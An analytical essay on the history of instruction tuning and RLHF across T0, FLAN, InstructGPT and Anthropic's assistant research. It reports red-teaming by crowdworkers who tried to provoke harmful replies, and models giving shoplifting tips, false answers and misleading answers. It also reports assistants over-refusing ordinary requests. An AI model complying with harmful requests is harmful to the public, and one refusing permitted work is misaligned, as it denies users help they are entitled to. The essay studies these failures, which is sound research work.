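Instruction tuning had made FLAN's 8-billion-parameter version worse, but T0 improved at 11 billion parameters, and Webson and colleagues report gains even at 3 billion. They suggest two possible reasons for the difference.

One difference is the base model. T0 is built on T5, which has separate parts for reading the request and writing the answer. FLAN's base model had learned only to continue text, while T5 first learned by filling in gaps, which earlier studies had found to be a much more effective form of pretraining.

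They also suggest that T0's templates were longer and more inventive. In one, the user says they are an administrator of the question website Quora who can merge duplicate questions, and asks whether to merge two particular ones. A model trained on such varied requests might learn something more general than how to recognize a few stock phrasings.

The team didn't test either explanation. Their results are some evidence against the second, since T0 made large gains with only one template per dataset. But those templates could still have varied in style across datasets. The gains at 3 billion parameters were also uneven. On 6 of the 11 datasets, the median for the 3-billion-parameter T0 was within a point of the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5's score.

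With less than a tenth of FLAN's parameters, T0 did better than FLAN on two entailment datasets and worse on some others. A well-organized public group could therefore have discovered instruction tuning without Google's largest models, though it would still have needed someone to release a good base model.

### Harmful content and bias

The T0 team paid a little more attention to harm than FLAN's builders had. They left out datasets they thought might teach the model to produce harmful text, including one built from a white supremacist forum. This removed some bad examples but added no examples of refusing a request or correcting a false belief. When the team asked T0++ whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, it answered "yes" to both. It completed "This man works as a" with "Architect" and "This woman works as a" with "Nanny".

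The researchers also ran a pronoun test in which the right answer sometimes fits a gender stereotype and sometimes goes against it. On the harder half of the test, T0's median accuracy was 71.7% when the answer fit the stereotype and 61.9% when it did not. The version of T0 trained with one template per dataset had a gap almost twice as large. The paper gives no figures for untuned T5 on this test, so we can't tell whether instruction tuning reduced or increased the bias.

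### Does the model follow the instruction?

A high score on an unseen task does not show how much the model relied on the instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) investigated this by deliberately giving models bad instructions. They reasoned that people who understand an instruction should do worse when it is misleading or irrelevant to the task. Albert Webson was also a lead author of the T0 paper.

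They used RTE, with "yes" and "no" as the permitted answers, and wrote five kinds of template:

- Instructive templates ask the right question, such as whether the premise justifies the hypothesis.
- Moderately misleading ones ask for a related task, such as whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise.
- Extremely misleading ones ask for an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news.
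- Irrelevant ones insert a stray sentence, for example about zoning or Japanese soup stock.
- Empty ones add no words at all.

The table averages the zero-shot accuracies that Webson and Pavlick report for the individual templates.

| Kind of template | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion | T0++, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
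| Extremely misleading | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Empty | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The small T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with good ones. The larger models were more sensitive to the wording, and T0++ was the most sensitive. T0 and T0++ are the same size, so training on more datasets seems to have helped, at least on this one task.

Even T0++ did suspiciously well with some bad templates. Its accuracy was 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the texts in RTE are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a complaint about Middle English inflections between the two sentences, but roughly 50%, no better than guessing, with three of the other irrelevant sentences.

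Webson and Pavlick also trained models on small numbers of labelled examples. After 16 examples, T0++ scored a median of 83.2% with good instructions and 82.7% with irrelevant ones. The scores were presumably this close because the examples already made the task clear. The permitted answers mattered more than the instructions, since models learned faster from an irrelevant question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog".

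Webson and Pavlick answer the objection that the models may ignore the added text by pointing out that scores differ between kinds of template. Another objection is that the models may be unable to judge entailment, which would hide any understanding of the instruction. This is a reasonable worry about untuned models, which scored barely above guessing without examples, but less so about T0++.

A harder problem is that they assumed how people would respond without testing it. Someone who sees two statements with a stray remark about soup between them might also guess that the question is whether one follows from the other. The misleading templates are better evidence, because each contains a clear request and the model appears to answer a different one.

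The T0 team knew of these doubts and declined to say why their method worked. They claimed only that written requests are a convenient format for training on many tasks, and that this training improves performance on new ones. This is a narrower claim than that T0 does what its user intends. If a user pastes in two sentences and asks whether they are grammatical, T0++ will often say whether the first entails the second. This counts as a success on the benchmark, even though the user asked something else. Webson and Pavlick warned that an illusion of instruction following could do more harm than having no instructions, because people would trust it.

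T0 was open to this kind of scrutiny because BigScience had published exactly which tasks the model had trained on. Webson and Pavlick chose not to test OpenAI's early instruction-following models because the company had not disclosed their training data, so outsiders could not tell which tasks were new to the models. OpenAI later compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's public data.

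## InstructGPT: an alignment team trains on customers' requests

OpenAI was offering customers a model trained to follow instructions before Google published FLAN. The company sells access to its models through an API, which lets outside developers send prompts from their own programs and get the model's output back. OpenAI deployed an earlier version of InstructGPT in January 2021, according to a footnote in its InstructGPT announcement. The FLAN paper appeared in September 2021 and the T0 paper in October.

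### A product a year before the paper

The early date fits Mishra's group having a version of GPT-3 called "davinci-instruct" to test in April 2021. In November, OpenAI (2021) listed its "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements to the API. InstructGPT became the API's default in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues describe the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team.

So the origin claim is false in its simplest form. The earliest commercial deployment among these cases came from people who called their work alignment research, and they couldn't have learned the method from the FLAN paper. A narrower claim is still true: language researchers arrived at instruction following independently at about the same time, and they published their data.

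The two routes also overlapped. OpenAI trained the early model only on demonstrations, answers people wrote for it to imitate. This was SFT on a wide range of requests, much like FLAN's training but with different data. RLHF, which OpenAI added later, is more plausibly an alignment invention. The company says it helped pioneer the method in its alignment research, and researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. But Ouyang and colleagues also describe the influence of earlier work on human feedback in translation and dialogue.

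The motives were mixed too. OpenAI described the API as a source of revenue to help cover its costs and as a push to make general-purpose AI usable. The alignment team wanted methods that would also work on future systems. They contrasted this with ordinary commercial fine-tuning, which aims to make a model do well at one company's particular use. They acknowledged that by working on current models, they weren't directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Their main measure of success was how often people preferred the model's answers, which a product team might well have chosen too.

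### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted to train on customers' real instructions, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 any because it handled them badly. The team therefore hired contractors, whom the paper calls labellers, to write the first prompts. The labellers invented some of the tasks and based others on uses that people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained the January 2021 model on this material. Once customers could use that model, they began sending it instructions, and the team trained later models on those.

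The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. The team took at most about 200 prompts from each organization and removed personal information from the training set.

About 40 labellers, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did the main work. The team chose them partly for how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. The table shows what the labellers and customers contributed to each stage of training.

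| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The three stages used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. Most prompts in the last two stages came from customers, but labellers supplied almost nine in ten of the prompts for demonstrations. Many of those are variants of the same instruction with different worked examples.

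### Three steps of training

First, the team trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), going through the data 16 times. The loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, normally a reason to stop, but people liked the model's answers better after more passes.

Second, they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r_\theta(x, y)$ for the reward model's score, where $\theta$ now stands for the reward model's parameters. The difference in scores for a pair is $d = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)$, and the loss for one prompt is an average over all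 its pairs:

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(d).$$

Here $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73, and the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss, which pushes the scores towards the labellers' order.

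Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the team could shift all the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of labellers in its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the model was probably close to the best possible with this data.

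Third, the team used reinforcement learning. The model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Write $\pi_\phi^{RL}$ for the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ for the supervised model it started from. With $E$ standing for an average, training maximizes

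$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right].$$

The term with $\beta$ penalizes the new model for moving away from the supervised model. The reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard enough against it can find answers that score well for bad reasons. The team set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the new model makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model did, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14 points of reward. People rated the answers poorly when $\beta$ was 0 or 2.

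The $\gamma$ term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. The team added it to restore other skills the model had lost. InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term.

As in SFT, the objective has no term for truth or harm. In the third step, the model can learn about them only through the reward model, which depends on what the labellers preferred.

### What labellers put first

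The team adopted the standards of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in a form close to Anthropic's. During training they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about".

So the team trained the model on one ranking of the standards and judged it by another. They did this because putting harmlessness first would mean teaching the model to refuse some requests, and which ones it should refuse depends on the application. Someone building a filter for abusive language may need examples of it. The team also worried that the model would start refusing innocuous requests. They left the matter to future work.

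Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. GPT-3 was harmless here only because it failed to answer, and the extra training removed that accidental protection. Ouyang and colleagues call this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation. Although the alignment team had an explicit standard of harmlessness, its model still mostly did what users asked, even when the request was harmful.

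The team also acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of particular people. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed the researchers' written guidance. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks. A customer's interests can also conflict with those of its users. For example, a company may want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what they want.

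### GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0 data

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Some of this advantage arose because the prompts alone didn't show GPT-3 what users wanted, so the team also added an introduction with worked examples before each of GPT-3's prompts. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good introduction, and labellers still preferred the larger InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

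To compare its data with the academic projects' data, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from the T0++ collection. All the models in the comparison started from GPT-3, so differences between base models can't explain the results.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained on FLAN data 78% of the time, and to the one trained on T0 data 79% of the time. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only InstructGPT had RLHF. But the SFT baseline, trained only on OpenAI's demonstrations, also did better than both, with roughly one-seventieth as many distinct training examples as the FLAN model. The paper calls the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than this baseline. That seems to understate the gap, since the paper also reports that the FLAN model won only 29.8% of its comparisons with the baseline,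 and the T0 model 26.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as requests for a story about a bear who befriends a seal. The researchers also think it is hard for academic datasets to match the variety of real users' inputs.

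This test favoured InstructGPT, because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the judges were labellers following OpenAI's guidelines. None of those customers had prompts in the training data. But the team used its own reward model to choose which saved version of each academic model to test, which probably helped those models, since it selected for the kind of answer the labellers liked. The results suggest that the FLAN and T0 data prepared models poorly for what OpenAI's customers wanted in 2021. The paper doesn't report how the FLAN and T0 models did on academic tasks, where they might have beaten InstructGPT.

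Labellers rated GPT-3 fine-tuned on academic data about as highly as GPT-3 given a well-chosen prompt. Any claim about contribution should therefore separate the method from the dataset. Fine-tuning on many written requests worked well for OpenAI, but most of its value to customers came from requests and answers that OpenAI had paid people to write. The researchers thought the broadest instruction-following model would use both academic data and data like OpenAI's.

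InstructGPT also followed some instructions that its training barely covered. More than 96% of the prompts were in English, yet the model could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog. When asked in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English. The team hoped that alignment training might carry over to inputs that people had not supervised, but offered examples rather than measurements. People could also easily check these answers, so the examples are weak evidence about work that nobody can check.

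### What the demonstrations did and what RLHF added

Labellers clearly preferred the model fine-tuned on demonstrations (the SFT baseline) to even a well-prompted GPT-3. RLHF improved the model further, and the result, InstructGPT, won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT baseline.

The results of the automatic tests, shown here for the 175-billion-parameter models, are more complicated. The toxicity scores are averages from the Perspective API, and higher is worse.

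| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

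The columns don't separate the steps perfectly, because reinforcement learning started from a slightly different supervised model. That model was trained on the demonstrations for two passes instead of 16, and also on some pretraining text.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Training on demonstrations made the model truthful more often, but nearly half of its truthful answers were uninformative. After RLHF, nearly all of its truthful answers were informative.

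The reported size of that gain is unreliable. Two creators of TruthfulQA, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, pointed out that its automatic scoring overstated the improvement from RLHF. When people rated the answers, the gains were small but statistically significant. Ouyang and colleagues first wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version of the paper they wrote only that it did so more often.

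Other evidence suggests that InstructGPT became more truthful. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine three model sizes and cover the whole training procedure. The 21% rate is still high for anyone relying on the summaries.

The training seems to have caused some mistakes. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. The team suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model had learned to favour hedging. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, and offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers claimed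 truthfulness rather than honesty because they had no way to compare the model's statements with what it believed.

### Toxicity and bias

To test toxicity, the team had the models complete the beginnings of sentences, many of them already unpleasant. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic completions than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. Human ratings showed the same pattern. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3.

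This looks more like better obedience than a stronger tendency to avoid abuse. Most of the obedience to offensive instructions seems to have come from RLHF, since the model trained only on demonstrations was less toxic than GPT-3 under all three conditions. But that model's text also fit the prompts least well and people liked it least, so the researchers suspected that it was giving very short or broken answers. RLHF probably increased obedience because labellers had put helpfulness first when they ranked answers and the reward model passed this preference on, not because RLHF undid good conduct that the demonstrations had taught.

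InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. The team tested this with pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun, for instance a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. They computed how strongly a model prefers one sentence to the other, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the model's probability for sentence $i$ of the pair. If a model finds both equally likely, the entropy is 1, its maximum. A split of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74. On the pronoun test, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On a second set of pairs, which covers other stereotypes, the scores were 0.410 and 0.413.

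Telling InstructGPT to be respectful worsened its scores to 0.696 and 0.243. This measure treats any strong preference as bias, even one that goes against the stereotype. The researchers thought the instructed model was simply more certain of its choices, and they found no clear pattern in the sentences it preferred.

### The cost and the alignment tax

Training InstructGPT took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% of the GPT-3 figure), and reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60 (1.6%). These figures leave out experimental runs and the labellers' pay, but the researchers say that even with both included, the total cost was a fraction of what was spent on training GPT-3.

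For OpenAI's customers, this small expense improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger. The researchers concluded that, at least for these uses, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones. This is good evidence that a company can have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment work. It mainly concerns helpfulness, since the comparison measured which answers people preferred.

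RLHF also made the model worse at some other tasks, and the team measured this alignment tax on academic datasets. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF, no pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD, version 2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Counting and comparing facts in a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
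| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

A plausible cause of the lost scores is that reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts, so the reward didn't protect skills that those prompts rarely called for. In experiments on the smallest model, the team raised the penalty for moving away from the supervised model to 100 times its usual strength, but the scores never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply.

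Mixing in pretraining text worked better. It recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost on SQuAD and two-thirds of that lost in translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered only about 15% of the loss on DROP, where the model trained only on demonstrations had already done badly. With a few worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP.

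The repair doubled the training time and erased some of RLHF's gain on TruthfulQA. People rated the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers also warned that using pretraining text could bring back bad behavior found in that text.

They considered the remaining tax low, and it was probably even lower for OpenAI than the table suggests. The biggest losses were in answering questions about a supplied passage, and such tasks made up only 2.6% of its customers' prompts.

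## Anthropic's assistant: helpfulness and harmlessness trained separately

OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training and left the question of refusals for later. Anthropic's researchers were building a similar assistant at about the same time, but they collected separate data on helpfulness and harm. This let them train one model on both kinds of data and another on helpfulness data alone, then compare how easily people could get each to say something harmful. The comparison is more direct evidence on the contribution claim than InstructGPT offers, because it shows how much harmlessness a model gains from helpfulness training alone.

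### A general assistant as a test bed

Askell and colleagues presented their December 2021 paper, which set out the three standards, as alignment research. They wrote that most earlier alignment work dealt with very specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative. Researchers had a good excuse for this until large language models gave them general, highly capable systems to study. The team therefore proposed to align a general assistant directly and see where they failed.

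They shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems will be a different kind of problem, but they wanted a baseline on current models first. They argued that repeated failure would also be useful, as a reason to be more cautious about building and releasing larger models.

Anthropic's researchers cited the academic work on training models on many simple tasks and credited it with producing instruction following, but they built their own assistant differently.

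### A prompt of fourteen conversations

Their first method needed no training. They put a 4,600-word prompt in front of the user's request, containing fourteen made-up conversations between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. The base model then answers in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much care, before the team had any tests to optimize it for.

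The assistant never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation in any of the conversations, but the models still often avoided harmful behavior. The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply a model favored. The prompt improved the results on harmlessness as well as on helpfulness and honesty, and larger models benefited more.

A much shorter prompt did almost as well. Contractors chatted with two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest reply each time. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, won 47% of comparisons when it was given one example conversation and compared with the same model given all fourteen. But the contractors may have missed real differences. A 13-billion-parameter model won 45% of its comparisons with the 52-billion-parameter one, and the researchers doubted that the two were so close,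 noting that the contractors had little training and a reason to finish quickly.

### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up space that the user's text could fill, and it increases the compute needed for every answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt doesn't solve this, because it has a different effect from prompting. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next. Fine-tuning on the same list teaches the model to count, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

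They therefore trained the model to act as if the prompt were present, a method they named context distillation. Write the prompt as $C$, other text as $X$, the original model as $p_0$ and the model in training as $p_\theta$. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token with possible values $i$, it is $\sum_i p_0(i) \log \frac{p_0(i)}{p_\theta(i)}$, where $p_0$ is the prompted model's probability and $p_\theta$ is the new model's, computed without the prompt. If there are two possible tokens and the prompted model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a new model that gives each of them 0.5 has a loss of about 0.19. If training moves the new model to 0.75 and 0.25, the loss falls to about 0.007, and it reaches zero when the two models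 agree. This loss trains the new model to match the prompted model's probabilities for every possible token, whereas SFT would push it towards one given token.

In practice the team proceeded as follows:

- They put the prompt in front of passages of text, half from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.
- They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on these passages and saved its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities.
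- They trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt, counting all other tokens together as a 51st option.

The distilled 52-billion-parameter model won 46% of its comparisons with the prompted one, so distillation kept most of the effect. Distillation also needed no new human-written answers, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write demonstrations.

Large models lost little capability. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distillation both slightly reduced accuracy, and the reduction did not clearly depend on model size.

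### How much harm the prompt prevented

Askell and colleagues also had the models complete sentence openings and scored the results for toxicity. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. The prompt reduced toxicity, especially in the larger models. But the prompted and distilled models received each opening inside a request for a non-toxic completion, while the plain models received only the opening. The lower scores may therefore reflect that request more than a general tendency to avoid abuse. InstructGPT's advantage on a similar test disappeared without an instruction to be respectful.

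A later experiment at Anthropic gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get models to behave badly. Models given the fourteen conversations were not significantly harder to provoke than models given one example conversation and no safety measure. The researchers acknowledged that this was inconsistent with the 2021 results, which came from fixed test questions rather than from people who could try another approach when the first one failed.

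Prompting the model to play a polite character makes bad replies less likely in some ordinary tests, but seems to offer little protection against a user who is trying to get them.

### Two tasks for crowdworkers

By April 2022 Anthropic had moved on to RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the new model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from the distilled models and, unlike OpenAI, trained on no demonstrations, only on people's choices between pairs of replies.

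The crowdworkers had two tasks. In one, they asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text, and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to draw out harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two. For this second task, the researchers trained the reward model to favour the reply the workers had not chosen. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

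Anthropic collected comparisons of replies from three groups of models. In the second group, the model generated several replies, usually 16, and workers saw the ones that an early reward model scored highest.

| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Distilled model, best of several replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
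| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The final reward model learned from all of this data, so nearly three-quarters of its comparisons concerned helpfulness. Before that, it had trained on comparisons taken from public websites, such as Stack Exchange answers with more or fewer votes, and Wikipedia pages before and after someone removed vandalism. Askell and colleagues had assembled about 8.3 million such pairs and found that they reduced the number of new human comparisons a reward model needed. So the assistant's standard for a good answer came partly from people who voted on websites for their own reasons.

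### A model trained only to be helpful

Bai and colleagues also trained models with RLHF on the helpfulness data alone. Crowdworkers found these far easier to lead into harmful replies than the models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers concluded that training only for helpfulness makes a system easier to use for harm. InstructGPT, for example, gave tips on shoplifting.

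This result is strong evidence against the idea that harmlessness comes with helpfulness. All of these models started from the same polite character, and the people who trained them for helpfulness were told to reward honesty and never to condone obviously bad or illegal behavior. The models trained for helpfulness were still much more vulnerable than those trained on the red-team data.

Harmlessness training made the model somewhat less helpful. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpful-only model to the combined one. But they preferred the combined model's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpful-only model. The researchers thought this happened because many of the writers' questions were easy, and because the questions were unlike the ones crowdworkers usually asked.

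### The conflict inside the reward model

The team measured the conflict more precisely by training reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of helpfulness data ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The team then tested how often each reward model picked the better reply, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

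A reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than guessing on the other. When a user asks for help with a robbery, for example, the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model trained only to reward helpfulness will keep choosing the wrong reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness data can favour a reply that avoids the question when the user needed an answer.

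Mixing the data largely solved this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. The researchers also tried giving the harmlessness data more weight in the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy across the two datasets was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1.

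Bai and colleagues suggest that large models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply the appropriate standard to each. If so, part of the conflict in small models comes from failing to recognize the kind of request, and more capable models should have less of it. Capability research would then contribute somewhat to harmlessness, although the large model still needed both datasets. The researchers also expected some conflict to remain, because caution sometimes means withholding help.

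Ganguli and colleagues tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and found that those trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness became harder to provoke into harmful responses as they grew. Plain and prompted models showed no such trend.

### Refusing too much

Early versions of the assistant overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data.

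A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on harmful requests and is easier to learn than being helpful, since the model only has to recognize that the request is harmful. The crowdworkers had also chosen the more harmful reply at every step, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the data contained few examples of how to respond well to someone who wants to do harm. The researchers would have liked the model to explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the person out of it.

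They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but some of the final model's replies still have it. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, the model answered that it was just an automated assistant and couldn't provide that information. Google's LaMDA had answered the same question with "Don't poison her. What's the problem?" Neither model gave instructions, but LaMDA's reply is closer to what a decent person would say.

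The researchers proposed that future work ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. So besides paying for harmlessness data, someone had to work out what good conduct looks like in these situations and collect examples of it.

### Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it

Another experiment in the April 2022 paper tested whether harmful requests could be detected from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. The team recorded activations for prompts from the helpfulness dataset, then measured how unusual a new prompt's activations were relative to those. With no harmful examples to learn from, the best version of this test had about an 85% chance of rating a random red-team prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt. With ten harmful examples, the chance rose to 94%.

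The test may partly detect differences in tone or subject, since people trying to provoke a model write differently from people who want help. But it suggests that a capable model already has much of the information needed to spot a harmful request. The helpful-only model's weakness probably came more from a lack of training to refuse than from a lack of information.

Pretraining supplied much of the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, and an informal prompt supplied its polite manner. Its tendency to refuse those requests under pressure came mainly from data that alignment researchers designed and paid for. Anthropic built a helpful assistant without instruction tuning on academic datasets, so that step contributed none of this.

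The data for training refusals was cheap to collect. According to Ganguli and colleagues, it came from 17,739 attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. If Anthropic had paid for all of those attacks at this rate, the wages would have come to roughly $27,000 to $34,000, excluding bonuses, computing and the researchers' time.

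Bai and colleagues collected no separate dataset for honesty, and the results there were weaker. Training improved the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, but crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. In the reward model's three most confident mistakes on the team's own tests, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The team concluded that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalizes them properly.

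### A company's interest in refusals

A defender of the incentive claim can reply that refusing harmful requests is also good business. A company whose assistant helps plan a robbery or insults customers may lose clients, face lawsuits or attract regulators. Bai and colleagues gave this view some support by calling aligned models "more user-friendly and deployable" than raw ones, and they saw little reason to release a model without alignment training.

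Anthropic's capability results strengthen the business case for training models to refuse harmful requests. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but it improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all the tests when the prompts included no worked examples. OpenAI had found losses even at 175 billion parameters, but mostly on different tests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If a company can spend a modest sum to teach a large model to refuse, and the model loses little ability, then even a small commercial reason is enough to do it.

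This reply is convincing for requests that would embarrass the company if the assistant complied. But it depends on a different incentive from the one that rewards helpfulness. Refusing to help with a robbery gives the user a worse product and mostly benefits other people. Customer satisfaction alone would favour the helpful-only model here, so the pressure to refuse has to come from the company's reputation, the law or its other clients.

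Bai and colleagues worried that companies might use the same methods to maximize engagement or persuasion, and that safety would suffer if alignment data became a competitive advantage. They recommended keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and sharing it openly. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and released the red-team attacks later that year.

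## Flan-PaLM: more tasks, and more agreement with the user

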